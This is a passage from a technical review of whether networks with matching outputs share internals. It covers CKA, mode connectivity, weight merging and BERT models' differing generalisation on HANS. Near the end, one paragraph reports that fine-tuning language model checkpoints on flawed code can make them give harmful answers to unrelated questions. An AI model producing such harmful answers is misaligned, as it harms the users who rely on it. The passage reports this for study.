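The "decision" is the first layer from which a simple probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The table shows that models with a high CKA can still give different answers, but it is less clear whether it shows that they reason differently.

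Untrained models scored higher than trained ones, which means much of the similarity cannot come from anything the models learned. The small number of inputs also inflates ordinary CKA. Each difficulty group contained about 200 problems, and the expected score for 2,000 units of pure noise on 201 inputs is 0.91. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, so the inflation should be smaller, but Usama and Chang's formula doesn't remove it. Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645 versus 0.584), so the gap is probably not just a flaw in CKA.

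But the gap depends on the subject. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and for everyday situations it was only 0.007. The unweighted average gap across the four subjects is about 0.02. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the result. The low score after the "decision" is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 they report for deep layers in another analysis.

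They also report that models share information about whether an answer is correct but do not use it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. This small effect is unsurprising because the probe had found so little information, and the information that does affect the answers could be in other directions.

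*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment that gives a clearer reason why similarity scores can fail to reflect function. A network learned to make two yes-or-no judgements about each input, an easy one that could be made using a weighted sum of the input and a hard one that couldn't. It made both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy judgement accounted for over half the variance in activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

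Most similarity measures, such as CKA, favour high-variance directions. As a result, a network that made both an easy and a hard judgement looked very similar to one trained only on the easy judgement and very different from one trained only on the hard one. In a version with several tasks, networks trained only on the hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks, even though they all solved the same hard tasks. This is partly because a hard function can have several natural representations that no linear map connects.

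Measures of representational similarity tend to respond to information that a layer contains but the network does not use. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tested several such measures by disabling parts of networks. All of them were more sensitive to changes in what a linear decoder could extract from a layer than to changes in the network's own performance.

### Whether training avoids the extreme cases

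A natural objection to the constructions is that gradient descent is unlikely to produce such networks. On this view, training reaches only a narrow part of the possible solutions, so networks with the same outputs usually have similar internals.

Ordinary training may well lead networks with the same outputs to have similar internals. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent seems to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even when the loss does not reward them. If it favours small norms, it tends towards solutions whose representations are determined by the data. Their own digit classifier had a task-specific representation when trained from small initial weights, and the elephants appeared only when the researchers forced them to. Weight decay, which is commonly used in training and penalises large weights, pushes in the same direction. Efficiency may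 rule out other cases where the outputs match but the internals differ. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption lets a system compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so its internal states need not have any readable relation to what it computes. But such computation is too slow for many practical uses.

CKA can match layers across training runs, and Konda's 50 transformers have features in common. Both findings are further evidence that training narrows the range of internals that can produce the same outputs. All of this evidence concerns broad features, though, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with hard tasks show that ordinary training can produce quite different representations of a function that every network has learned perfectly.

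He and colleagues looked for differences in finer detail, by finding the smallest set of components that carries a particular piece of information. They used an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, and separately on a second, "donor" input.
2. Replace the activations of a chosen set of components in the first run with those from the donor run.
3. Check whether the output is now the one that the donor's information dictates.
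4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for every candidate set, and find the smallest set whose success rate passes a threshold.

Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

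They did the same for six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while the other five models, which differed from one another only in random seed, needed two each. At a threshold of 95%, those five no longer all needed the same number. All six models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%.

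These networks were trained, so such differences also occur outside constructed examples. But counting components can exaggerate them. Two almost identical networks get different counts if the best pair of heads succeeds 94% of the time in one and 96% in the other. In one language model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. It seems unlikely that the model's method changed twice. Equal counts don't establish that two networks have the same internals either, because two units in one may have different functions from two units in the other.

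The reply therefore seems right about the extreme cases, since training probably makes it rare for networks with the same outputs to have wholly unrelated internals. It seems too optimistic about the rest, because networks can still differ in which components produce the outputs, and how many. How much these differences matter depends on how detailed an explanation is. The finding that the answer depends mainly on prime positions is likely to hold for a 51st transformer trained on Konda's recipe, but a claim about 20 particular units would need checking in that network.

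## Whether a low-loss path shows that two networks compute the same thing

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. When the average performs as well as the originals, they may be versions of the same solution, and there is decent evidence for this in some networks. But experiments with very wide networks suggest that an average can also work for another reason, which does not require the two networks to have anything in common.

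### When the average blends similar layers

The best support for the inference comes from Zhou and colleagues (2023), who studied pairs of networks with aligned units and pairs that had branched from a shared checkpoint. In both cases, each layer of the averaged network computed roughly the average of what that layer computed in the two originals.

To see how this can happen, let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and let a and b be the activations that the layer receives in each. Biases are left out, and λ is now the share of network A in the mixture. If the merged layer receives λa + (1 − λ)b, its weighted sums are

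λ²·W_A a + (1 − λ)²·W_B b + λ(1 − λ)·(W_A b + W_B a).

The last bracket holds the cross-terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. Zhou and colleagues' condition, commutativity, is that the cross-terms add up to the same thing as the ordinary terms:

W_A b + W_B a = W_A a + W_B b.

Since λ² + λ(1 − λ) = λ, the expression then reduces to λW_A a + (1 − λ)W_B b, the average of the two originals. Applying ReLU to this average must also give the average of the two networks' ReLU outputs, which it does for any unit whose weighted sum has the same sign in both networks. The next layer then receives an average of the two networks' activations, and the same argument applies to it.

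Commutativity can also be written (W_A − W_B)(a − b) = 0. Identical weights satisfy this equation, so Zhou and colleagues reasoned that weight matching works by bringing the two sets of weights close together. But Ito and colleagues found that most of the distance remains after matching. They also predicted the loss barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends of the path, a method that is accurate only for nearby networks. The predicted barriers were 2.96 for VGG11 and 7.52 for ResNet20, whereas the measured barriers were 0.04 and 0.17.

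Commutativity does not require closeness, though. It holds if the difference between the weights has no effect on the difference between the activations, which can happen if the two networks agree in the directions that carry most of the signal. On this account, a low barrier after matching shows a real similarity between the networks, but only in those directions.

### When two computations run side by side

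Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds and averaged their weights without aligning them first. As they made the networks wider, the averaged network's accuracy rose until it was comparable to that of the originals.

Their explanation starts from the same cross-terms but requires each of them to vanish:

W_A b = 0 and W_B a = 0.

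They call this reciprocal orthogonality. Each network's activations fall where the other's weights ignore them, so the two computations do not interfere.

We can see the difference by adding two spare units to the example network f(x) = relu(2x) + 3·relu(−x). Network A then has input weights (2, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (1, 3, 0, 0). The table shows the result of averaging A with each of three other networks.

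| Partner | Input weights | Output weights | Average's output at x = 1 | Average's output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, in the same units | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| f, in the spare units | (0, 0, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Absolute value of x, in the spare units | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 1 |

The average computes f/2 in the second row and (f + |x|)/4 in the third. In both rows, doubling its output gives the mean of the two networks' outputs. The average therefore acts as an ensemble, a group of networks with averaged outputs, whether or not the two networks compute the same function.

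The general formula follows layer by layer. Let a_ℓ and b_ℓ be the outputs of layer ℓ in the two networks.

1. Both first layers receive the same input x, so the merged layer's weighted sums are λW_A x + (1 − λ)W_B x. If ReLU treats the two parts separately, the layer outputs λa₁ + (1 − λ)b₁.
2. Suppose layer ℓ − 1 outputs λ^(ℓ−1) a_(ℓ−1) + (1 − λ)^(ℓ−1) b_(ℓ−1). Multiplying this by λW_A + (1 − λ)W_B gives λ^ℓ W_A a_(ℓ−1) + (1 − λ)^ℓ W_B b_(ℓ−1), plus cross-terms that reciprocal orthogonality sets to zero.
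3. If ReLU again treats the parts separately, layer ℓ outputs λ^ℓ a_ℓ + (1 − λ)^ℓ b_ℓ.

After L layers, the merged network outputs λ^L f_A + (1 − λ)^L f_B, because each layer scales A's weights by λ and B's by 1 − λ. When the averaged layers are similar, cross-terms make up for this shrinkage, but here there are none.

At the midpoint, the output is the mean of the two networks' logits multiplied by 2^(1−L), or one eighth of the mean for a network with four layers. Suppose the mean logits for two classes are 8 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 99.97%. The merged four-layer network outputs logits of 1 and 0, which lowers that probability to 73%. It still picks the right label, but its cross-entropy on that input rises from 0.0003 to 0.31. Ito and colleagues therefore recalibrate the merged network's temperature, a single number that divides all the logits before they become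 probabilities. They fitted it on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the rest.

Recalibrating amounts to rescaling the last layer's weights, which moves the network off the straight line. A low barrier in calibrated loss is therefore not linear mode connectivity in the strict sense, although accuracy along the line needs no correction. The formula also implies that the ensemble gives the two networks similar weight only near the middle of the line. With four layers and λ = 0.75, it weights one network 81 times as heavily as the other.

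The condition on ReLU is a separate assumption. It fails when a unit's weighted sum is positive in one network and negative in the other. For example, relu(2 − 1) is 1, but relu(2) + relu(−1) is 2. The condition holds with no error if at most one of the two sums is nonzero. Ito and colleagues calculate that, for long vectors of unrelated random numbers, applying ReLU before or after adding gives results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Their wide networks had a higher similarity, which they attribute to the two networks using mostly different units.

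### How well the ensemble explanation holds up

The table gives the barriers at the midpoint as a mean and standard deviation over three merges, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Width | Accuracy barrier, no matching | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Calibrated loss barrier, no matching | Calibrated loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
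| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Matching gave worse results in three of the four rows, but three merges with spreads this wide cannot show that matching does harm, and the paper's appendix reports that it tends to lower the barrier at every width. The results do show that these networks hardly need matching.

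A more telling experiment shuffled the units of both networks at random before averaging. At large widths the average stayed accurate, and the calibrated loss barrier was about the same as with weight matching. The plain networks had 8,192 units in each hidden layer, so a random shuffle would pair almost no unit with its counterpart. The pairing of similar units therefore does not explain why these averages worked.

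Other measurements fit the explanation. As the networks became wider, the cross-terms shrank in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same input. Commutativity hardly held anywhere beyond that layer. The merged activations shrank with depth in the plain networks, as the formula predicts, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restores their scale.

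Ito and colleagues tested whether wide networks simply tolerate almost any change to their weights. They moved a network in a random direction, as far as the distance to its partner. In wide networks, accuracy and loss barely changed. But the hidden activations also stayed nearly the same, whereas those of two trained networks that far apart do not nearly match. Tolerance also would not explain why the average of the two networks needs a new temperature.

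The effect depends on the training recipe as well as on width. The main experiments used strong weight decay, which leaves most units of a wide network almost idle, so two networks can interfere less with each other. With a thirtieth of that weight decay, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again, and reciprocal orthogonality failed. Networks trained with Sophia, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss, also had clear barriers on everything but MNIST, though the researchers did not retune the other settings for Sophia.

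### Adding a digit classifier to a clothing classifier

If the ensemble explanation is right, one should be able to produce the effect on purpose, without extreme widths. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for the reordering P of one network's units that makes the cross-terms as small as possible, by minimising the average over inputs of

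‖W_A P b‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a‖².

This search does nearly the opposite of weight matching, which puts similar units in the same position. It moves B's active units to positions that have little or no effect in A. The table shows test accuracy averaged over three pairs trained on the same data.

| Network | Originals | Average, no reordering | Average, weight matching | Average, cross-terms minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
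| Plain network, 512 units per layer, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Same, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, usual width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

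The first row is a problem for the view that connected networks are the same. Two reorderings of the same network both give a good average, one by pairing similar units and the other by keeping active units apart. The single-basin conjecture is only that some suitable reordering exists, and finding one does not show in which of these two ways it works.

In the follow-up, Ito and colleagues then merged two plain networks trained on different tasks, one to classify MNIST digits and the other to classify Fashion-MNIST clothing. Both networks have ten outputs, but the first output stands for the digit 0 in one and for T-shirts in the other. After reordering, they added the two sets of weights instead of averaging them. Adding gives each network's weights a factor of 1 instead of ½, so the activations no longer shrink with depth, and in the ideal case the merged network outputs the sum of the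 two networks' logits.

On the combined test images, the merged network's logits had a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with those of the ensemble. Its loss was 1.19, compared with 1.52 for the best of the standard merging methods. Part of that gap may come from the scale of the logits, because the standard methods averaged the weights and the temperature was not recalibrated. But the new method was also much more accurate, and accuracy does not depend on scale. The method also worked for networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With ResNet-20 at 16 times its usual width, the merged network was 83.3% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble and 65.3% for MuDSC-Align, which pairs units with similar weights and activations.

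A network that classifies digits and one that classifies clothing are different models. If their weights can be merged into one working network, then a successful merge is not by itself evidence that the original networks compute the same thing.

This experiment does not strictly test LMC, however. The sum of two sets of weights is twice their average, so it does not lie on the line between them, and Ito and colleagues measured no loss along a path between the digit and clothing networks. (For pairs trained on the same data, they found low calibrated loss throughout the triangle formed by the two networks and their sum, but they tested only one pair per setting.) A low-barrier path would mean little here anyway, because each network has learned only half of the combined task. Both ends of the line would therefore have a high loss, which the barrier formula would subtract. The experiment weakens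 the argument that networks that can be merged are the same, but it is not a strict counterexample.

### Connected networks and what they get right

A more direct check is whether connected networks answer the same inputs correctly. Yunis (2026) made this check in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, in a chapter first published in 2022. Each group of networks shared an early stretch of training and then split into many branches with different data orders. If the split came late enough, random mixtures of the branches' final weights had a lower training loss than the branches, while random changes to those weights almost always raised it. The low-loss region was also high-dimensional. In one case it had over 300 corners, with no sign that they lay in a lower-dimensional space.

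Under the straight-path test, all the networks in such a group count as the same model. But where training accuracy was imperfect, the share of training examples that every network in the group got right was well below the accuracy of any single network. The share was lower still for networks drawn from separate groups. Yunis concludes that the ability to interpolate between networks is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

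A large gap is unsurprising when the measure counts over many networks. If ten networks were each right on 90% of examples and their errors were independent, all ten would be right on only 35%. The comparison between groups suggests that connected networks share somewhat more correct answers than unconnected ones, though this may only be because the counts across groups include more networks. I think the result shows that connected networks can make different mistakes, but not that they work differently. This still means that a low barrier can't replace a comparison of outputs.

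Two networks can also get the same inputs right for different reasons. Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how mode connectivity relates to similarity in networks' mechanisms. According to Ito and colleagues, Lubana's group characterised a network's mechanism by its invariances, the changes to an input that don't change the network's output. For example, changing the background colour should not affect the output of a network that identifies digits by shape, nor should changing the shape affect a network that relies on colour.

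If LMC occurs because averaging blends similar layers, a low barrier is some evidence that both networks in such a pair use the same cue. If the average works as an ensemble, it can combine a shape network with a colour network, and the loss will stay low as long as shape and colour point to the same label. To find out whether the networks use the same cue, one would have to test them on images where the cues conflict. The path adds little to this test because it needs only the two original networks.

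### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about things one can measure in a given pair of networks.

| What to measure | If the average blends similar layers | If two computations run side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cross-term W_A b compared with W_A a | Similar | Close to zero |
| Units in the same position | Active on the same inputs | Mostly active in only one network |
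| Activations at the midpoint, without normalisation | Keep roughly their size | Halve with each layer, relative to the sum of the originals |
| Effect of shuffling the units at random | The barrier returns | Little or none |
| Ordinary widths | Pairing similar units lowers the barrier | The average fails unless a search separates the active units |

The cross-terms are the most direct test. If two layers have the same weights and receive the same activations, W_A b equals W_A a, which is nonzero unless the layer maps its input to zero. Otherwise, no layer can fully satisfy both accounts, though a real pair of networks could fall between them or differ from one layer to the next.

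Comparing matched units is easier and gives a similar answer. In the wide networks, Ito and colleagues found that the two networks' active units overlapped less as width increased, but weight matching restored the overlap. So the networks did have similar units, even though averaging the networks worked without pairing them.

Results at ordinary widths support the first explanation, at least in part. For VGG-11 at its usual width, averaging without any reordering gave 60.9% accuracy, and weight matching raised this to 80.4%. Matching could hardly have helped that much if the networks had no similar units. A low barrier is much harder to interpret at 32 times the usual width, where ResNet-20 has provided some of the best-known evidence for the single-basin conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues used a different training recipe, so their networks may not have had the idle units that the ensemble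 explanation requires. Measuring the cross-terms would show which explanation is right.

If a low-loss path between two networks means they compute the same thing, then two networks B and C that are each connected to A should also be connected to each other. Ito and colleagues aligned B and C to A in two ways, once by weight matching and once by searching directly for the lowest loss at the midpoint. Both methods gave low barriers to A, but the barrier between B and C was smaller with weight matching, which had also indirectly aligned the main directions of B and C. The direct search had aligned almost nothing. It may have found reorderings that keep active units apart, but this analysis came before the idea of reciprocal orthogonality and did not measure the cross-terms.

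## Whether agreement on a test set extends to other inputs

Mathematically, two networks that agree on one kind of input can disagree to any extent on another. In practice, if they have the same design and training data and give nearly all the same answers, we might expect them to have learned the same rule and so to agree on unfamiliar inputs too. The best evidence on this comes from a set of 100 text classifiers, because different research groups have applied versions of all five criteria to them.

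### One hundred models with nearly the same answers

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. The task, MNLI, is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

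On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, models this accurate would agree at most about 73% of the time. Their error consistency is therefore at least 0.74, well above the 0.60 for Jordan's image classifiers. These models agree on held-out data about as much as models from separate training runs do at best.

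McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence that shares most of its words with another usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. HANS includes pairs where this check gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. The table shows accuracy on five types of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50%.

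| What the second sentence gets wrong | Lowest of 100 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misuses a noun from a phrase such as "by the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misreads a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Misreads two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Treats a passive sentence as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The best and worst models on swapped sentences must disagree on at least 66% of those sentences, whereas an average pair of models disagrees on about 7% of ordinary sentences. So high agreement on held-out inputs does not reliably extend to other inputs, even when the models share almost all their initial weights.

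However, unusual inputs do not always reveal a difference between models. All 100 models failed on passives, so any two agreed on at least 92% of those pairs. They all did well whenever the shortcut gave the right answer. Someone who tested only these types would have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because held-out performance gives no reason to prefer one over another.

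They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For instance, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions can help a classifier identify cancer in the training images, but a new patient's skin may have no such marks. In that case, we would expect every run to learn the same bad rule. If training is underspecified, some runs may learn a good rule and others a bad one. The uniform failure on passives looks more like a structural failure, while the wide spread on swapped sentences looks more like underspecification.

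D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger BERT of 340 million weights, using five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best held-out MNLI score would hardly improve accuracy on HANS. The models' HANS scores also correlated weakly, at most about 0.2, with their scores on eleven other tests, including tests of negation, spelling errors and numerical reasoning. Two models that behave alike on HANS may therefore differ on negation.

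Image classifiers also disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained classifier, BiT, 30 times. They compared the resulting models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of objects in unusual settings.

| Classifier | Average disagreement, ImageNet (classes also in ObjectNet) | Average disagreement, ObjectNet |
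|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Lower accuracy probably explains part of this increase, since ResNet-50 was right on only 25.9% of ObjectNet images and two models that are both wrong often give different answers. But the copies also differed in quality, since their accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than they would by chance. On heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the originals.

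Models that behave alike on a test set can also differ on inputs from ordinary use, such as photographs from a clinic's new type of camera. These are more realistic than pixelated photographs or the sentences in HANS, which were designed to defeat a shortcut and which real users may rarely submit. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation. They show two models in which the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type.

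### Detecting the difference with ordinary sentences

HANS revealed the differences between McCoy and colleagues' models because its designers had guessed which shortcut to look for. Detecting such differences without knowing the shortcut in advance would be more useful. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tried this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) by measuring the loss along straight lines between the weights of the same 100 models, using only ordinary MNLI sentences.

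Their measure, the convexity gap, is a stricter version of the loss barrier. Write θ(λ) for the point a fraction λ of the way from one model to the other, and B for the loss barrier between two points. Then

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ from 0 to 1 of B(θ(β), θ(γ)).

The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. The loss often falls near the ends of a line between fine-tuned models, so the ordinary barrier can miss a bump in the middle. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The ordinary barrier is 0 because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

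Juneja and colleagues grouped the models so that convexity gaps were small within a group and large between groups. This produced two groups, of 88 and 12 models.

| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference, in standard deviations of the larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| HANS pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |

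The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on these HANS pairs. A test of the weights that used only ordinary sentences therefore identified models that rely heavily on word overlap. The models' agreement on ordinary sentences did not reveal this reliance.

The last column shows that, relative to the usual spread, the clusters differ even more in ordinary accuracy than on HANS, so one could argue that the smaller cluster simply contains worse models. Juneja and colleagues reply that its members tend to do better on another part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly accepts any complete clause in a sentence as true, for example by inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". A model has to recognise the clause to make this mistake. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence more like an unordered set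 of words, while the larger one uses its grammar. This explanation is reasonable, and it makes it unlikely that general quality alone accounts for the difference on HANS.

The result may not depend on the straight path. When Juneja and colleagues used ordinary distance between weights instead of the convexity gap, the clusters were similarly clear and also predicted HANS scores. Plain barrier height worked less well. Distance between weights is meaningful here because all the models started from the same BERT weights. Juneja and colleagues also applied Ainsworth and colleagues' matching methods to the units within each attention head and found that the units were already in the right order.

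Models in the same cluster can still behave differently. Within the larger cluster, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so two models connected by a low-loss path could differ a lot on unusual sentences. A curved path is even weaker evidence of similar behaviour. Juneja and colleagues easily found curves of nearly constant MNLI loss between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly, but the loss on HANS rose sharply along the way.

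### Where in the network the models diverge

Brown and colleagues compared the ten models that scored highest on the word-overlap part of HANS with the ten that scored lowest. They stitched the models together without a trained connecting layer and tested the hybrids on ordinary MNLI sentences.

Joining two models in their early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When the cut was more than three quarters of the way through the network, joining models from the same group still barely reduced accuracy, but joining a high-scoring model to a low-scoring one reduced it a lot. This difference appeared without running the stitched networks on any HANS sentences.

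Brown and colleagues also found that CKA separates the two groups in the same late layers. CKA is presumably lower between the groups than within them, although they describe it as higher in their main text. They seem to have reversed the direction there, because in their appendix they convert CKA into a distance, for which higher values mean less similarity, and report that the groups form two distinct clusters.

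Brown and colleagues chose the groups by their HANS scores, so their experiment shows that stitching and CKA can confirm a known difference between extreme cases. Juneja and colleagues had used the convexity gap alone to find the groups, but Brown and colleagues did not try this with stitching or CKA. Models with middling HANS scores might be much harder to separate.

Ding and colleagues used all 100 models and HANS in one of their tests of similarity measures, which produced the correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 for sentence pairs built to defeat a shortcut. The measures used representations of ordinary MNLI sentences, so they too detected some of the difference without any HANS data. But correlations of this size are too weak to predict whether a particular pair of models will agree.

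### Where internal tests miss the difference

The clusters are less informative on other tasks. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to recognise duplicate questions and again found two clusters. They tested these models on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with their words rearranged. Average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 43.6% in one cluster and 42.4% in the other. The clusters were much easier to tell apart by their ordinary scores (87.9% and 87.2%), so a path test added little. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 accounted for all the large gaps. It did better than the others on sentences from new sources, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

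A different starting model can also remove the pattern. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues examined copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI and found convexity gaps about as large as those for BERT, but no clear clusters. In another experiment with BERT, they trained the classifier on top by itself before fine-tuning the whole network. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps but shifted the distribution of HANS scores only slightly. Much of the variation on HANS therefore does not seem to depend on large gaps between the models.

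The measures failed most seriously when the pretraining seed also varied. In Ding and colleagues' hardest test, which used 100 smaller BERT models from ten pretraining seeds, no measure correlated above 0.24 with differences in accuracy on antonyms, or above 0.12 with differences in accuracy on numbers. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces AD-CKA, a measure for comparing whole networks, and reports correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. These correlations are higher, but they still leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

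These results may differ from those for the original 100 models because the fine-tuned models share a starting point. Models fine-tuned from the same weights differ in little besides strategy, so a difference in strategy can stand out. Separate pretraining runs probably differ in many ways that don't affect the test in question, and a similarity score combines all of them. But the tests also concern different skills, so the pretraining seed may not be the only reason.

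### Differences that appear only after further training

Two pretrained networks can also look alike until someone fine-tunes them. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* with 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The networks learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. Each city appeared only as a code, so the networks had to infer the cities' locations from the statements.

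Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the training questions, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. Although the networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The median network answered 89% of held-out unmixed questions correctly, and networks that failed on the mixed questions did as well on the unmixed ones as those that succeeded.

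A linear probe of the activations, taken before fine-tuning, identified the best networks somewhat better than pretraining loss did. Fifteen of the 278 networks reached 30% or more on the mixed questions. The 10% of networks with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of these fifteen, about as many as expected by chance. The top 10% by the probe included seven. The probe is therefore useful for choosing candidates, but it missed the other eight.

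Yang and Park tested whether the representation caused the difference. They took two networks that generalised badly and trained them to match either the outputs of a network that generalised well or its activations after the fifth of six layers.

| What the weak networks copied | Accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The strong network's outputs | About 7% for both |
| The strong network's layer-5 activations | 28% and 27% |

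This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. They also had the weak network imitate 274 different networks, and its later accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy of the network it imitated.

The comparison with copying outputs is less conclusive because matching outputs raised agreement on the most probable next token only from 81% to about 84%. Some of the remaining disagreement probably involved tokens that no network could predict, such as which city a statement would mention next. The modest increase in output agreement did not help, but that result does not show that two networks with identical outputs would generalise differently after fine-tuning.

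Yang and Park obtained a similar result with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, language models that researchers had pretrained several times from different seeds. They tested two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. With the smaller model, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 40.3% when a run received activations copied from a stronger run, compared with 25.6% for a control that received its own activations. With the larger model, copying from a stronger run beat the control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers. Copying activations from early layers did not help either model, which fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the BERT models diverged late in the network. The larger Pythia model has 410 million weights, far fewer than current commercial language models, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for those.

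The effect of further training can vary even among versions of one network. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining, after fine-tuning each on code with security flaws. Such fine-tuning can make a language model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints measurably more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints.

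## What each criterion permits one to do

People usually ask whether two networks are the same model because they have a use in mind, and most uses require the networks to match in only one respect. For example, averaging their weights requires a low loss along the line between the two sets of weights, while replacing one network with the other requires matching outputs. Passing the test for one use may be no evidence that the networks are suitable for another.

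### Averaging the weights of two networks

A low loss barrier justifies averaging two networks if one measures it on the data the averaged network will be used on and both original networks do well on that data. The second condition matters because the barrier can also be zero when two bad networks have an equally bad average.

Output agreement doesn't determine whether two networks can be merged by combining their weights. The example network f and its swapped copy have identical outputs, but averaging their weights gives a network that is wrong for every negative input. Ito and colleagues, however, merged two networks that do different tasks, a digit classifier and a clothing classifier, by adding their weights.

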